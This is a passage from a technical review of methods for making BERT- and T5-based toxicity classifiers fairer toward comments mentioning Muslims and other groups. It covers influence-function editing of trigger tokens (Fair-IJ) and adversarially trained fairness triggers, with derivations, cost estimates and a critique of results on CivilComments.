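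$$\hat{H} = \lambda I + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n} g_n g_n^{\top}.$$

Here *g<sub>n</sub>g<sub>n</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> is the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the product of the gradient's *i*-th and *j*-th numbers, and λ is a small positive constant that makes the matrix invertible. This replacement needs no second derivatives, and it never has negative curvature, so it avoids the reversed signs just described. An algebraic identity updates the inverse one gradient at a time:

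$$\hat{H}_{n+1}^{-1} = \hat{H}_n^{-1} - \frac{\hat{H}_n^{-1} g_{n+1}\, g_{n+1}^{\top} \hat{H}_n^{-1}}{N + g_{n+1}^{\top}\hat{H}_n^{-1} g_{n+1}}, \qquad \hat{H}_0^{-1} = \lambda^{-1} I.$$

The average of gradient products is known as the empirical Fisher matrix. As Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) explain in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, it uses the training labels, while the true Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model's predictions. Suppose the classifier assigns a probability of *p* to "toxic" and the label *y* is 1 for toxic and 0 for harmless. The comment's contribution to the true matrix is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), and its contribution to the empirical one to (*p* − *y*)<sup>2</sup>. For a harmless comment with *p* = 0.9, these factors are 0.09 and 0.81. The empirical matrix thus overstates the curvature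 for comments that the model gets badly wrong. The two matrices agree on average only if the predicted probabilities match how often comments carry each label.

The update above still involves a *D* × *D* matrix for *D* trainable numbers. To avoid storing one, Sattigeri and colleagues derived a version that keeps only two vectors, here called *o* and *u*. It starts from *o*<sub>1</sub> = *g*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>1</sub> = *v* and then repeats

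$$o_{n+1} = o_n - \frac{o_n\,(g_{n+1}^{\top} o_n)}{N + g_{n+1}^{\top} o_n}, \qquad u_{n+1} = u_n - \frac{o_n\,(g_{n+1}^{\top} u_n)}{N + g_{n+1}^{\top} o_n}.$$

The last *u* is the estimate of *H*<sup>−1</sup>*v*. An exact version would need the product of the current inverse and each new gradient. The researchers use *o<sub>n</sub>* in place of that product, assuming that consecutive gradients are close.

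Under that assumption, the first formula only multiplies *o<sub>n</sub>* by the number *N*/(*N* + *g*<sub>n+1</sub><sup>⊤</sup>*o<sub>n</sub>*), so *o* always lies along the first gradient, *g*<sub>1</sub>. Every update to *u* then adds some multiple of *g*<sub>1</sub>, and the final estimate is always *v* + *c* *g*<sub>1</sub> for some number *c*. The other gradients affect only *c*.

A case with two parameters shows how large the error can be. With *N* = 2, λ = 1, gradients (1, 0) and (0, 2), and *v* = (1, 1), the matrix *Ĥ* is diagonal with entries 1.5 and 3, so the correct product is (0.67, 0.33). The printed recurrence gives (0, 1). It removes the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, although the second should have shrunk the most. These two gradients are very different, but so are those of a toxic and a harmless comment, which can be neighbours in a shuffled dataset.

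Taken literally, the recurrence scores each comment mostly by how closely its gradient aligns with the gradient of the gap, with a correction that depends on which comment came first. However, in a test on a toy dataset with networks five units wide, the scores matched exact ones well after rescaling. The toy problem may have been too simple to expose the flaw, or the program may not follow the printed formula. Outsiders cannot check the code, which Sattigeri and colleagues say is proprietary.

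### One product for all comments

Computing *H*<sup>−1</sup>*g<sub>n</sub>* separately for every comment would take 269,038 runs of the recurrence. Fair-IJ needs only one for the scores. Because *H* is symmetric,

$$\nabla M^{\top} H^{-1} g_n = g_n^{\top}\left(H^{-1}\nabla M\right),$$

and the vector in brackets, *r*, is the same for every comment. The software computes *r* once and then takes its dot product with each *g<sub>n</sub>*. This order of operations is standard. Grosse and colleagues call it one of the main computational advantages of influence functions over retraining, and *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), which works on making the product itself more accurate, uses the same final step.

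The single product yields only the scores. The edit also requires applying *H*<sup>−1</sup> to the gradients of the dropped comments. Because this operation is linear, the software can sum those gradients first, so each candidate edit needs one more product, however many comments it drops.

### Choosing how many comments to drop

Sattigeri and colleagues found that dropping only the *k* comments with the highest scores reduced the gap more than dropping every comment with a positive score, as expected if the linear approximation worsens as the edit grows. They multiply the estimated products by a scale because WoodFisher recovers the Hessian only up to a constant factor. The printed algorithm adds one comment at a time and stops when the validation gap stops falling. In the experiments, they searched over 40 values of *k* between 0 and 2,000 and seven scales from 0.01 to 10.

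The scale multiplies every step equally, so in principle it can make up for the missing 1/*N*. But with 269,038 comments, 1/*N* is about 0.000004, far below the smallest scale in the search. Unless the approximate inverse is too small by a similar factor, the edit will not match the result of retraining without the dropped comments. It is better understood as a step in a promising direction, with its length chosen using the validation data.

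Both choices minimise only the validation gap. A constant predictor would score perfectly on this criterion, so only the restricted range of edits protects the classifier's accuracy. In the experiments with BERT, edits to the trigger-token classifiers lowered balanced accuracy by 1.1 to 2.3 points. A user could easily add a minimum for balanced accuracy to the search.

The search also takes longer with tokens than with a head. If only the head changes, BERT's output for each validation comment stays the same and can be reused. If the tokens change, every comment must go through the whole model again. One pass over the 133,782 test comments took three minutes on an Nvidia A100 processor. At that speed, testing all 280 combinations on the 45,180 validation comments would take just under five hours, much less than the 24 hours for a training run of 100 passes over the data.

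### What a small number of parameters saves

The full Hessian of ten virtual tokens (7,680 numbers) has about 59 million entries. At four bytes each, they take up 236 megabytes, which fits on a laptop. The Hessian for all of BERT's weights would take up about 48 petabytes. The table also includes the two kinds of classifier head from the same study, assuming a single output.

| Numbers covered | Count | Full Hessian | Stored gradients of 269,038 comments |
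|---|---|---|---|
| Linear head | 769 | 2.4 MB | 0.8 GB |
| Four virtual tokens | 3,072 | 38 MB | 3.3 GB |
| Ten virtual tokens | 7,680 | 236 MB | 8.3 GB |
| Head with two hidden layers | 689,153 | 1.9 TB | 742 GB |
| All of BERT | about 110 million | 48 PB | 118 TB |

Inverting a Hessian over *D* parameters takes on the order of *D*<sup>3</sup> operations. At ten trillion operations a second, this takes about a twentieth of a second for ten tokens and roughly 4,200 years for all of BERT.

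Training also adjusts the token classifiers' linear head. Including it raises the parameter count for ten tokens to 8,449 and the size of the Hessian to 286 megabytes. Sattigeri and colleagues attribute the efficiency to the "relatively few trigger parameters" and do not specify whether their edit also changes the head. A linear head alone has a tenth as many parameters as ten tokens, so tokens are less efficient than a head and are worth using only if they make the classifier better or fairer.

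Fair-IJ never stores the Hessian. Its recurrence keeps a few vectors, each of which takes up 31 kilobytes for ten tokens and 440 megabytes for all of BERT, so storing them would not have ruled out using the full model. A more valuable benefit of having only 7,680 parameters is that the software can build the damped matrix *Ĥ* and invert it exactly, without assuming that consecutive gradients are alike. Fair-IJ does not take advantage of this. It could also use the true Fisher matrix with little extra computation, because in a two-way classifier the gradients for the two possible labels are multiples of each other.

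Even with only a few tokens, computing each *g<sub>n</sub>* requires a forward and a backward pass through the whole of BERT. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* that computing gradients for an entire dataset takes as much computation as one training epoch, or one pass over the data. For Fair-IJ, that is little compared with the original 100 epochs, but it grows with the size of the frozen model.

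Google researchers separately used gradients for a small set of parameters to clean training data. In *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (2023), they flipped 30% of the training labels, then trained ten virtual tokens on frozen models of up to 62 billion weights to recognise offensive remarks. For each remark the classifier got wrong, they looked for the training examples with the most similar gradients, each consisting of 768 to 8,192 numbers, depending on the model. The method uses no Hessian. In each round, the researchers relabelled the 20 examples that came up most often and trained the tokens again, rather than editing the tokens directly. With an 11-billion-weight T5 model, the wrong labels had cut average precision, a measure of how well a classifier ranks offensive remarks above harmless ones, from 0.97 to 0.45, and the procedure raised it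 to 0.76.

### Bias from pretraining stays out of reach

Fair-IJ scores only the comments used to fit the tokens and the head, not the text BERT was pretrained on. If BERT learned an association between Muslims and violence in pretraining, removing comments from the toxicity data cannot erase it from the frozen weights. At best, the edit produces tokens that counteract it.

A moderator cannot tell from the scores whether the gap comes from the frozen weights. The scores sum to zero at the minimum, so some comments get positive scores even if the entire gap comes from those weights. A comment's score describes how the gap would change if that comment were weighted differently, not how the gap arose. A moderator who treats the highest-scoring comments as the source of the unfairness could therefore blame comments that only provide a way to offset it.

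Chen, Si and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, worked out what it would take to go further back. One of their two cases fits virtual tokens exactly: pretraining produces weights *W*, which then stay fixed while a second stage trains new parameters θ. Let ε be a small extra weight on one pretraining text *z*. With the fairness gap in place of their test loss, the formula is

$$\frac{dM}{d\varepsilon} = \left[\nabla_W M^{\top} - \nabla_\theta M^{\top} H^{-1} \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta\,\partial W}\right]\frac{dW}{d\varepsilon},$$

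where *F* is the loss of the second stage and *H* its small Hessian. The first term in the brackets is the direct effect of different frozen weights on the gap. The second accounts for the fact that training would also arrive at different tokens on top of them.

The change in the frozen weights, *dW*/*dε*, is the hard part to compute. It requires the inverse Hessian of the pretraining loss over all the pretrained weights, along with the gradient of that loss on the text *z*. For BERT, the Hessian is the same 48-petabyte matrix as before. Its size doesn't depend on the number of virtual tokens, so using only a few of them doesn't make it easier to trace unfairness to pretraining text.

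Later researchers made such calculations feasible for larger models by approximating the Hessian. Bao and colleagues traced the answers of a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model back to its pretraining text. They first narrowed the search to texts similar in meaning to the question, because gradients for the whole corpus would have taken too much computation. In one case, the model wrongly answered that fortune cookies come from China. The article with the highest influence was relevant but did not support the mistake. It said that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China and described a similar cookie from 19th-century Japan.

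Bao and colleagues assume that fine-tuning changes all the weights slightly, and their analysis excludes the embeddings, where virtual tokens enter. Tracing a token classifier's gap back to pretraining would require access to the pretraining data and combining Chen and colleagues' formula for frozen weights with a modern approximation of the pretraining Hessian.

### Other ways to make influence affordable

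Reducing the number of trainable parameters was one of several ways to reduce the computation, and the others have since advanced much further. They can also be used to study fairness, because the influence formula accepts any differentiable quantity. Replacing the gradient of a test loss with the gradient of *M* is enough to make a general attribution method score examples by their effect on a gap.

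Kronecker factors shrink the Hessian without reducing the number of weights. The approximation treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the matrix with two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights. Its exact block of the Hessian would take up 22 terabytes, while the two factors take up 40 megabytes. EK-FAC refines this approximation by adding a correction for each weight. Grosse and colleagues used it on models of up to 52 billion weights. On a small test model, Bao and colleagues needed 3.6 seconds to score 500 examples with EK-FAC, compared with 914 seconds for a slower reference method, though preparing the factors took over an hour. EK-FAC was also less accurate, as its ranking had a correlation of 0.61 with the reference ranking.

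Low-rank adapters (LoRA) also leave few parameters to train. Sun and colleagues compared several attribution methods, including LESS, which compresses the gradients of LoRA weights to about 8,200 numbers per example, close to the 7,680 of ten BERT tokens. Their own method scores examples by comparing text embeddings of 384 numbers, without using gradients. To train the system that produces those embeddings, they first had to fine-tune a small language model on 10,000 subsets of data.

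The third approach compresses the gradients of the full model. Heo and colleagues note that an uncompressed gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes per example at two bytes per number. They project it onto the directions that matter most for influence and keep little more than the sign of each coordinate. On models with 1 to 32 billion weights, their method used less than 16 kilobytes per example and was competitive with other compression methods that used over 100 times as much. For comparison, the gradient of ten BERT tokens takes up 15 kilobytes at two bytes per number. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) stores each layer's gradient as a product of two thin matrices. It scaled to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples, using up to 20 times less storage than LoGRA, an earlier method.

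Storage was a good reason to restrict influence calculations to a few tokens in 2022. These results have largely removed that reason, but the tokens still make the model easier to edit. Compressed gradients are enough to rank examples, but not to update the model's weights. To do that, a researcher would have to recompute the gradients of the dropped examples and approximate the inverse Hessian for billions of weights, or else retrain. With virtual tokens, the edit changes only a few thousand numbers at the input, plus the head if it is also updated, and restoring the old values undoes it.

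## Experiments that remove the influence of biased examples from trigger tokens

Sattigeri and colleagues tested Fair-IJ on CivilComments, a collection of reader comments on online articles that became public after the hosting platform closed in 2017. At least ten people rated each comment for toxicity. They used the same training, validation and test split as *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark for testing models when their data shifts. The two groups are comments that mention Muslims and all other comments.

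*A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (Duchêne, Jamet and colleagues, 2023) gives good reason to choose this group. It compared sixteen classifiers on the same collection, and comments about Muslims were among those for which the classifiers had the most trouble telling harmless remarks about a group from abuse that mentions no group.

The IBM team trained three kinds of classifier on frozen BERT: a linear head, a head with two hidden layers, and a linear head with 4, 8 or 10 trigger tokens. They trained each one with five seeds, then made two edited versions of it, one to shrink the equalised odds gap and one to shrink the demographic parity gap. The two versions have separate balanced accuracies. The team also tried trigger tokens on T5 but reports no error bars for those results.

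In the table, each arrow points from the unedited classifier's value to the edited classifier's value, and the number after ± is the standard deviation of the edited gap across seeds.

| Trained part | Equalised odds gap | Balanced accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 tokens | 0.360 → 0.102 ± 0.035 | 57.5 → 56.0 | 0.268 → 0.042 ± 0.060 | 57.5 → 55.2 |
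| BERT, 8 tokens | 0.317 → 0.113 ± 0.040 | 58.2 → 56.5 | 0.254 → 0.071 ± 0.069 | 58.2 → 56.4 |
| BERT, 10 tokens | 0.348 → 0.110 ± 0.045 | 58.3 → 57.2 | 0.234 → 0.089 ± 0.056 | 58.3 → 56.6 |
| BERT, linear head | 0.314 → 0.125 ± 0.011 | 58.4 → 58.6 | 0.246 → 0.011 ± 0.004 | 58.4 → 57.1 |
| BERT, head with two hidden layers | 0.326 → 0.126 ± 0.011 | 59.3 → 59.8 | 0.261 → 0.008 ± 0.004 | 59.3 → 58.6 |
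| T5, 4 tokens | 0.150 → 0.019 | 59.9 → 52.8 | 0.170 → 0.008 | 59.9 → 55.2 |
| T5, 8 tokens | 0.141 → 0.019 | 59.1 → 52.6 | 0.157 → 0.002 | 59.1 → 56.4 |
| T5, 10 tokens | 0.150 → 0.027 | 59.3 → 54.5 | 0.158 → 0.004 | 59.3 → 54.9 |

Every edit shrank its gap. With tokens on BERT, the equalised odds gap fell by 64–72% and the parity gap by 62–84%.

The parity results need careful interpretation because the two groups contain different shares of toxic text. In the *WILDS* test set, 1,627 of the 6,982 comments that mention Muslims are toxic, or 23%. Duchêne and colleagues put the toxic share of the full collection of about two million comments at 8%. A perfect classifier would therefore have a parity gap of roughly 0.15, so an edit that reduces the gap to 0.01 makes it smaller than perfect accuracy would. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves that if a classifier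 has no parity gap, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' toxic shares. The equalised odds results are therefore better evidence here, unless one distrusts the labels.

### How weak the classifiers were

The margin over chance (balanced accuracy minus 50 points) is half the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. The unedited classifier with four tokens had a balanced accuracy of 57.5%, so it flagged toxic comments only 15 percentage points more often than harmless ones.

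Training all the weights works much better. *WILDS* reports results for DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, trained with balanced losses on toxic and harmless comments. Among comments that mention Muslims, it classified 80.7% of the harmless ones and 72.1% of the toxic ones correctly, a balanced accuracy of about 76% on a group whose comments are hard to classify. The frozen BERT classifiers didn't reach 60% on the whole test set, so the Fair-IJ experiments tested the edit on classifiers that few moderators would want to use.

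Part of the weakness may come from the classifiers' decision threshold. A model trained mostly on harmless comments learns to flag rarely, so its balanced accuracy is low even if it ranks comments well. In the *WILDS* experiments, showing a fully trained model toxic and harmless comments equally often raised its accuracy on the worst-served group from 56% to 69%. Sattigeri and colleagues give no measure of ranking for their text classifiers, so their results don't show how much of the weakness comes from poor ranking and how much from a badly placed threshold. The same doubt applies to the edits, because an edit that lowers every predicted probability a little could reduce both the gap and the balanced accuracy without changing the ranking. A new threshold might then restore much of both.

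### Tokens compared with classifier heads

Sattigeri and colleagues describe the tokens as "performing equally well in lowering the disparity", which holds on average for equalised odds. The edited tokens ended with gaps of 0.102 to 0.113, slightly below the two heads' 0.125 and 0.126, and the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. But the tokens' balanced accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.7 points, while the heads' rose by 0.2 and 0.5.

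The claim fails for demographic parity, where the heads reached 0.011 and 0.008 while the tokens stopped at 0.042, 0.071 and 0.089. The difference from the linear head is only about one standard error with four tokens, so chance could explain it, but it is about three standard errors with ten.

The spread across runs matters more than the averages. With four tokens, the parity gap averaged 0.042 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.060. Because a gap cannot be negative, one or two runs must have done far worse than the others, and at least one must have ended with a gap of about 0.11 or more. The same arithmetic gives a similar minimum for the worst run with eight and ten tokens. No run with either head can have ended much above 0.02. Someone who edits a head can therefore expect roughly the published result, but someone who edits tokens has to check each run and may have to discard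 some.

The tokens did not help before the edit either. On BERT, the linear head alone reached 58.4% accuracy, and adding tokens gave 57.5% to 58.3%, despite 3,072 to 7,680 more trainable numbers. This differs from the description by Sattigeri and colleagues of prompt tuning and prefix tuning as more powerful than updating only a classifier head, but it fits the finding by Lester and colleagues that input vectors are least effective on small models. The classifiers with tokens also responded less predictably to the edit.

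### The constant predictor as a check

An edit can always shrink a gap by pushing a classifier towards a constant predictor, and discarding flags at random is the simplest way to do so. If a moderator keeps a share *c* of the flags, every flag rate falls to *c* times its old value, and so do both gaps and the margin over chance:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{random}} = c \cdot \text{gap}_{\text{before}}, \qquad c = \frac{\text{BA}_{\text{after}} - 50}{\text{BA}_{\text{before}} - 50}.$$

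Here BA is balanced accuracy in per cent. The formula gives the gap that random discarding would have left for the same loss of accuracy, and an edit has to leave a smaller gap than that. With four tokens on BERT, the equalised odds edit cut the margin from 7.5 points to 6.0, so *c* is 0.8. Random discarding would have left a gap of 0.288, and Fair-IJ left 0.102.

| Model | Margin lost, equalised odds edit | Gap with random discarding / with Fair-IJ | Margin lost, parity edit | Gap with random discarding / with Fair-IJ |
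|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 4 tokens | 20% | 0.288 / 0.102 | 31% | 0.186 / 0.042 |
| BERT, 8 tokens | 21% | 0.251 / 0.113 | 22% | 0.198 / 0.071 |
| BERT, 10 tokens | 13% | 0.302 / 0.110 | 20% | 0.186 / 0.089 |
| T5, 4 tokens | 72% | 0.042 / 0.019 | 47% | 0.089 / 0.008 |
| T5, 8 tokens | 71% | 0.040 / 0.019 | 30% | 0.110 / 0.002 |
| T5, 10 tokens | 52% | 0.073 / 0.027 | 47% | 0.083 / 0.004 |

The BERT edits pass this check comfortably. None of the averages includes a collapsed run. With five runs, no single run can be more than two standard deviations from the mean, so every run of the edited token classifiers must have had a balanced accuracy of at least 52.8%. Lower accuracy also doesn't automatically shrink the gap. When the IBM team trained the linear head with a penalty based on HGR, a statistical measure of dependence between predictions and group, balanced accuracy fell to 53.0% and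 the equalised odds gap rose from 0.314 to 0.372.

The T5 results for equalised odds are much harder to interpret. With eight tokens, the gap fell from 0.141 to 0.019, which looks better than any BERT result, but balanced accuracy also fell, from 59.1% to 52.6%. The edited classifier therefore flagged toxic comments only about 5 percentage points more often than harmless ones, down from 18. Discarding 71% of its flags at random would have reduced the gap to 0.040. The edit's gap was about 0.02 smaller, but without error bars there is no way to know whether another seed would show the same advantage. On BERT, the edited equalised odds gap varied between seeds by 0.035 to 0.045.

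This result is expected from a search that minimises only the validation gap and sets no floor for accuracy. The parity edits on T5 are more convincing. With eight tokens, the gap dropped to 0.002, compared with 0.110 for random discarding, although the margin fell by 30%.

Sattigeri and colleagues describe T5 as much larger than BERT but do not specify which version they used, and T5 comes in sizes from well under a billion weights to 11 billion, so we can learn little from the experiment about how the method scales. Even without editing, tokens on T5 had less than half the equalised odds gap of tokens on BERT, with slightly higher balanced accuracy. If that holds across seeds, changing the frozen model can narrow the gap substantially without any editing.

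### Fewer wrong flags, or fewer flags

The equalised odds gap can shrink because the model wrongly flags fewer harmless comments about Muslims or because it catches less of the abuse aimed at them. The published results add together the differences between groups in false positive and true positive rates and don't give the rates for each group, so they don't show which change narrowed the gap.

Overall balanced accuracy is a poor guide to how well an edited classifier detects toxic comments that mention Muslims, because only 5% of test comments mention Muslims. If 8% of the test comments are toxic, as in the full collection, about 15% of the toxic comments mention Muslims. If an edited classifier missed a further quarter of the toxic comments that mention Muslims, overall balanced accuracy would fall by about 1.9 points, which is within the range of accuracy losses for trigger tokens on BERT.

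The number of dropped comments does not rule this out. Fair-IJ could remove up to 2,000 comments, less than 1% of the training data. But if the training set has roughly the same proportions as the test set, as *WILDS* says, it contains only about 3,300 toxic comments that mention Muslims, and a selection concentrated on them could remove more than half. Removing the influence of that many would make the classifier flag fewer comments about Muslims. A list of the dropped comments, or separate true and false positive rates for the two groups, would show whether this happened.

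### The simpler penalty

Fair-IJ's main competitor in the experiment was gap regularisation, which adds the smooth version of the gap, multiplied by a strength λ, to the training loss. It requires no Hessian and no influence scores, though it does require group labels for the training comments and a new training run for each value of λ. The IBM team tried it on both heads but not on the tokens, so their experiments cannot show whether influence scores are a better way to make tokens fair than a penalty would be. (Zhang and colleagues did train tokens for fairness on the same dataset, but without comparing them with Fair-IJ.)

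On the heads, Fair-IJ's advantage over the penalty depends on the measure. With λ = 1, the penalty brought the equalised odds gap to 0.144 on both heads, not far from Fair-IJ's 0.125 and 0.126. The demographic parity gap was 0.071 on the linear head and 0.054 on the larger one, clearly worse than with Fair-IJ. These figures are about the same as those for tokens edited with Fair-IJ, and the penalised heads had higher balanced accuracy (56.9% and 58.2%, against 55.2% to 56.6%). For making a classifier on frozen BERT fairer, an ordinary penalty on a head would have worked at least as well as edited trigger tokens.

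The comparison also favours Fair-IJ in how much tuning each method received. The researchers searched 280 combinations of settings for Fair-IJ but report only two penalty strengths, λ = 0.2 and λ = 1. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 roughly halved the parity gap on both heads, so a stronger penalty might have reduced it further. The paper also gives two different parity gaps for the penalised linear head at λ = 1, 0.185 in the main text and 0.071 in the appendix. Fair-IJ's gap on that head is seventeen times smaller than the first figure and six times smaller than the second.

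Sattigeri and colleagues also report no tests on text that combine Fair-IJ with other fairness methods. On two tabular datasets, applying other methods to models that Fair-IJ had already edited often gave a better balance of accuracy and fairness than those methods achieved alone.

### Replications and related work

No independent team appears to have repeated the trigger-token experiment, and no published work appears to extend it to models that generate text. Exact replication would be difficult because the code is proprietary, but the data are public and the algorithm is short enough to reimplement from the description.

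To extend the method to text generation, a researcher would first need a differentiable score for how differently a chatbot treats two groups, because a chatbot returns whole replies instead of one probability per comment. Sattigeri and colleagues note that their method also suits regression and classification into several classes, but the experiments cover only yes-or-no decisions.

Later papers have each used part of this idea. *IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions to reweight training examples for fair classification and reports an average improvement of about 50% across 28 combinations of dataset and fairness measure. It does not use virtual tokens or generate text. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) applies influence functions to large language models that generate text, but to reduce toxicity overall rather than to make the models treat groups alike.

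Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, also use virtual tokens to counteract chosen training examples. They first fine-tuned models such as the 7-billion-weight LLaMA-2 on movie reviews, business reviews and exam questions. They then froze the weights and trained 10 to 50 virtual tokens with a three-part loss. The first part pushes the model towards an empty answer such as "neutral" or "unknown" on the examples it should forget. The second rewards correct answers on the other examples, and the third keeps the model's probabilities on them close to their old values. Accuracy fell sharply on the examples to be forgotten and little on the others.

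This goal differs from Fair-IJ's. A model that never saw a particular review in training could still recognise it as positive, so a model that answers "unknown" is not behaving as if the review had been left out. Bhaila and colleagues also selected the examples by topic or by the people they mention, not by influence. They did not measure the gap between groups, and they ran each experiment once.

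The closest independent support comes from the Google study *Gradient-Based Automated Iterative Recovery for Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, which used gradients on ten virtual tokens to find wrong labels. Unlike Fair-IJ, the study actually retrained after each correction, using three seeds. On the 11-billion-weight T5, the gradient method raised average precision to 0.76, compared with 0.36 for relabelling randomly chosen examples and 0.39 for relabelling examples with similar sentence embeddings. Deleting the selected examples instead of relabelling them also worked reasonably well on a small T5. Gradients with respect to a few virtual tokens can therefore identify training examples that harm a classifier. But the researchers had flipped the harmful labels themselves, and such errors are easier to correct than a gap between groups that may originate in the frozen weights.

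## Experiments that train tokens to equalise decisions between groups

FairReprogram, the method of Zhang and colleagues, includes the gap between groups in the training loss from the start, whereas Fair-IJ trains trigger tokens for accuracy and repairs them afterwards. FairReprogram also begins with a stronger classifier. The researchers trained all of BERT's weights to recognise toxic comments, froze them, and then learned a short "fairness trigger" that goes after every comment. The trigger therefore only has to make an existing classifier treat groups more alike.

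Zhang and colleagues used the same CivilComments split as the IBM team and divided its 269,038 training comments into 223,858 for the classifier and 45,180 for the trigger. Their groups cover gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, so their gaps are not comparable with those of Fair-IJ, which concern only comments that mention Muslims.

### An adversary that guesses the group

Training chooses the trigger δ to minimise the sum of two terms:

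$$\min_{\delta}\ \Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{util}}(\delta) + \lambda\, \max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log d_{\phi}(Z \mid \hat{Y}, Y)\big]\Big\}.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the toxicity labels. The second comes from an adversary *d*, a small network with parameters φ that predicts the comment's group *Z* from the classifier's prediction *Ŷ* and the true label *Y*. Training adjusts the adversary to improve its predictions and the trigger to make them worse. A larger λ gives the adversarial term more weight relative to accuracy. To aim for demographic parity instead of equalised odds, the researchers remove the true label from the adversary's inputs.

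The toxicity classifier from the first section flags 30 comments in group A and 16 in group B, so an adversary that receives only a flag can predict "group A" and be right 65% of the time. That advantage disappears under demographic parity. If the adversary also receives the true label, a flag on a toxic comment doesn't help it predict the group, because two-thirds of toxic comments belong to group A whether or not the classifier flags them. But while 47% of harmless comments belong to group A, 64% of the flagged ones do. The adversary therefore gains only from wrong flags on harmless comments, which account for the whole equalised odds gap.

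If the adversary is as good as possible, the second term measures, up to a constant, how much the prediction reveals about the group. A poorly trained adversary can fail to detect a gap, and training then does not adjust the trigger to close it.

Zhang and colleagues build each position of the trigger as a weighted average of BERT's word embeddings, with weights that add up to 1. A "soft" trigger can use any such weights. A "hard" trigger must put all the weight at each position on one vocabulary entry, so a person can read it as a string of words and word pieces. To train a hard trigger, the software feeds the highest-weighted entry to the model but updates the weights as if it had fed in the weighted average. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a five-word trigger has about 150,000 trainable weights, even though the frozen model receives only five vectors of 768 numbers from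 it.

### How a constant trigger could hide the group

Every comment gets the same trigger, so it isn't obvious how the trigger could remove a difference between groups. Zhang and colleagues explain it with a simplified classifier. They assume that each word depends either on the true label ("idiot") or on the group ("mosque"), but never on both. The classifier uses only two summaries of the text, namely what the label words imply about toxicity and what the group words imply about the group:

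$$\hat{Y} = h\big(\,p(Y \mid \text{label words}),\; p(Z \mid \text{group words})\,\big).$$

The second summary introduces the bias. The theorem treats the trigger as another group word. As the probability of one group given the trigger alone approaches 1, the mutual information between the prediction and the true group, conditional on the true label, approaches zero, so the classifier approaches equalised odds.

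Bayes' rule shows why. Suppose comments about Muslims and comments about Christians are equally common. The group words in one comment favour "Muslim" by 9 to 1 and those in another favour "Christian" by 9 to 1, so the classifier puts the probability of "Muslim" at 0.9 and 0.1. If both comments then receive a trigger that is 999 times as common in comments about Christians, the odds of "Muslim" become 9 to 999 and 1 to 8,991, and the probabilities fall to about 0.009 and 0.0001. The difference in probability has shrunk from 0.8 to less than 0.01, so a classifier whose output changes smoothly with this probability will treat the comments almost identically.

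A comment's own words can outweigh the trigger. If they favour "Muslim" by 10,000 to 1, the comment would still have a probability of 0.91 after the trigger. The theorem therefore assumes that such strong group words are rare. It also assumes that words provide independent evidence, as in the example, and that their order doesn't matter, though it plainly does for BERT.

In practice, a more important assumption of the theorem is that the classifier never saw the trigger during its own training. Otherwise, it could learn that the trigger appears in every comment and carries no information. A moderator who later retrains the classifier with the trigger in place could therefore undo the masking. The theorem doesn't cover the IBM trigger tokens, because the classifier head was trained alongside them.

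The assumption that label words and group words don't overlap is least plausible for toxic comments, because a slur both identifies a group and is evidence of abuse. A trigger that hides the slur's information about the group may also weaken its information about toxicity. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real features can be entangled and rely on experiments to show that false group information still has an effect.

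The theorem doesn't explain the results for demographic parity, either. Even if a trigger hid the group completely, the classifier would still flag more comments in the group with more toxic text, so a trigger that removes the parity gap must do more than hide the group.

### Results on Civil Comments

The table gives averages over three runs with five-word triggers. About 11.3% of the comments are toxic, so a classifier that never flags anything would be about 88.7% accurate. "Strongest adversary" means the largest λ that Zhang and colleagues report for each trigger.

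| Method | Accuracy (%) | Equalised odds gap | Accuracy (%) | Demographic parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier, no trigger | 92.3 | 0.054 | 92.2 | 0.036 |
| Soft trigger, λ = 0 | 92.0 | 0.040 | 91.9 | 0.018 |
| Soft trigger, strongest adversary | 91.7 | 0.011 | 90.7 | 0.001 |
| Hard trigger, strongest adversary | 90.1 | 0.014 | 89.3 | 0.002 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning of all weights, λ = 0.7 / 0.5 | 92.4 | 0.042 | 90.9 | 0.007 |
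| Adversarial fine-tuning of all weights, λ = 1 | 88.8 | 0.000 | 88.8 | 0.000 |
| Adjusting the outputs with a linear programme | 91.5 | 0.031 | 91.3 | 0.032 |

The soft trigger cut the equalised odds gap by 80% and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. Discarding flags at random until accuracy fell by the same amount would have left a gap of about 0.045. The hard trigger's result is much less convincing, because random discarding would have reduced the gap to about 0.020 at the hard trigger's level of accuracy.

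Fine-tuning every weight against an adversary did worse than triggers on equalised odds, although it changes far more of the model. This may be partly due to the choice of settings. At λ = 0.7 the gap had barely changed, at λ = 1 the classifier gave the same prediction for every input, and no values in between were tested. Zhang and colleagues also tried a penalty without an adversary, to check whether unstable adversarial training fully explained the result, and the triggers still did better. Triggers and fine-tuning performed similarly on demographic parity. A soft trigger with a weaker adversary reached a gap of 0.009 at 91.3% accuracy, compared with 0.007 at 90.9% for fine-tuning.

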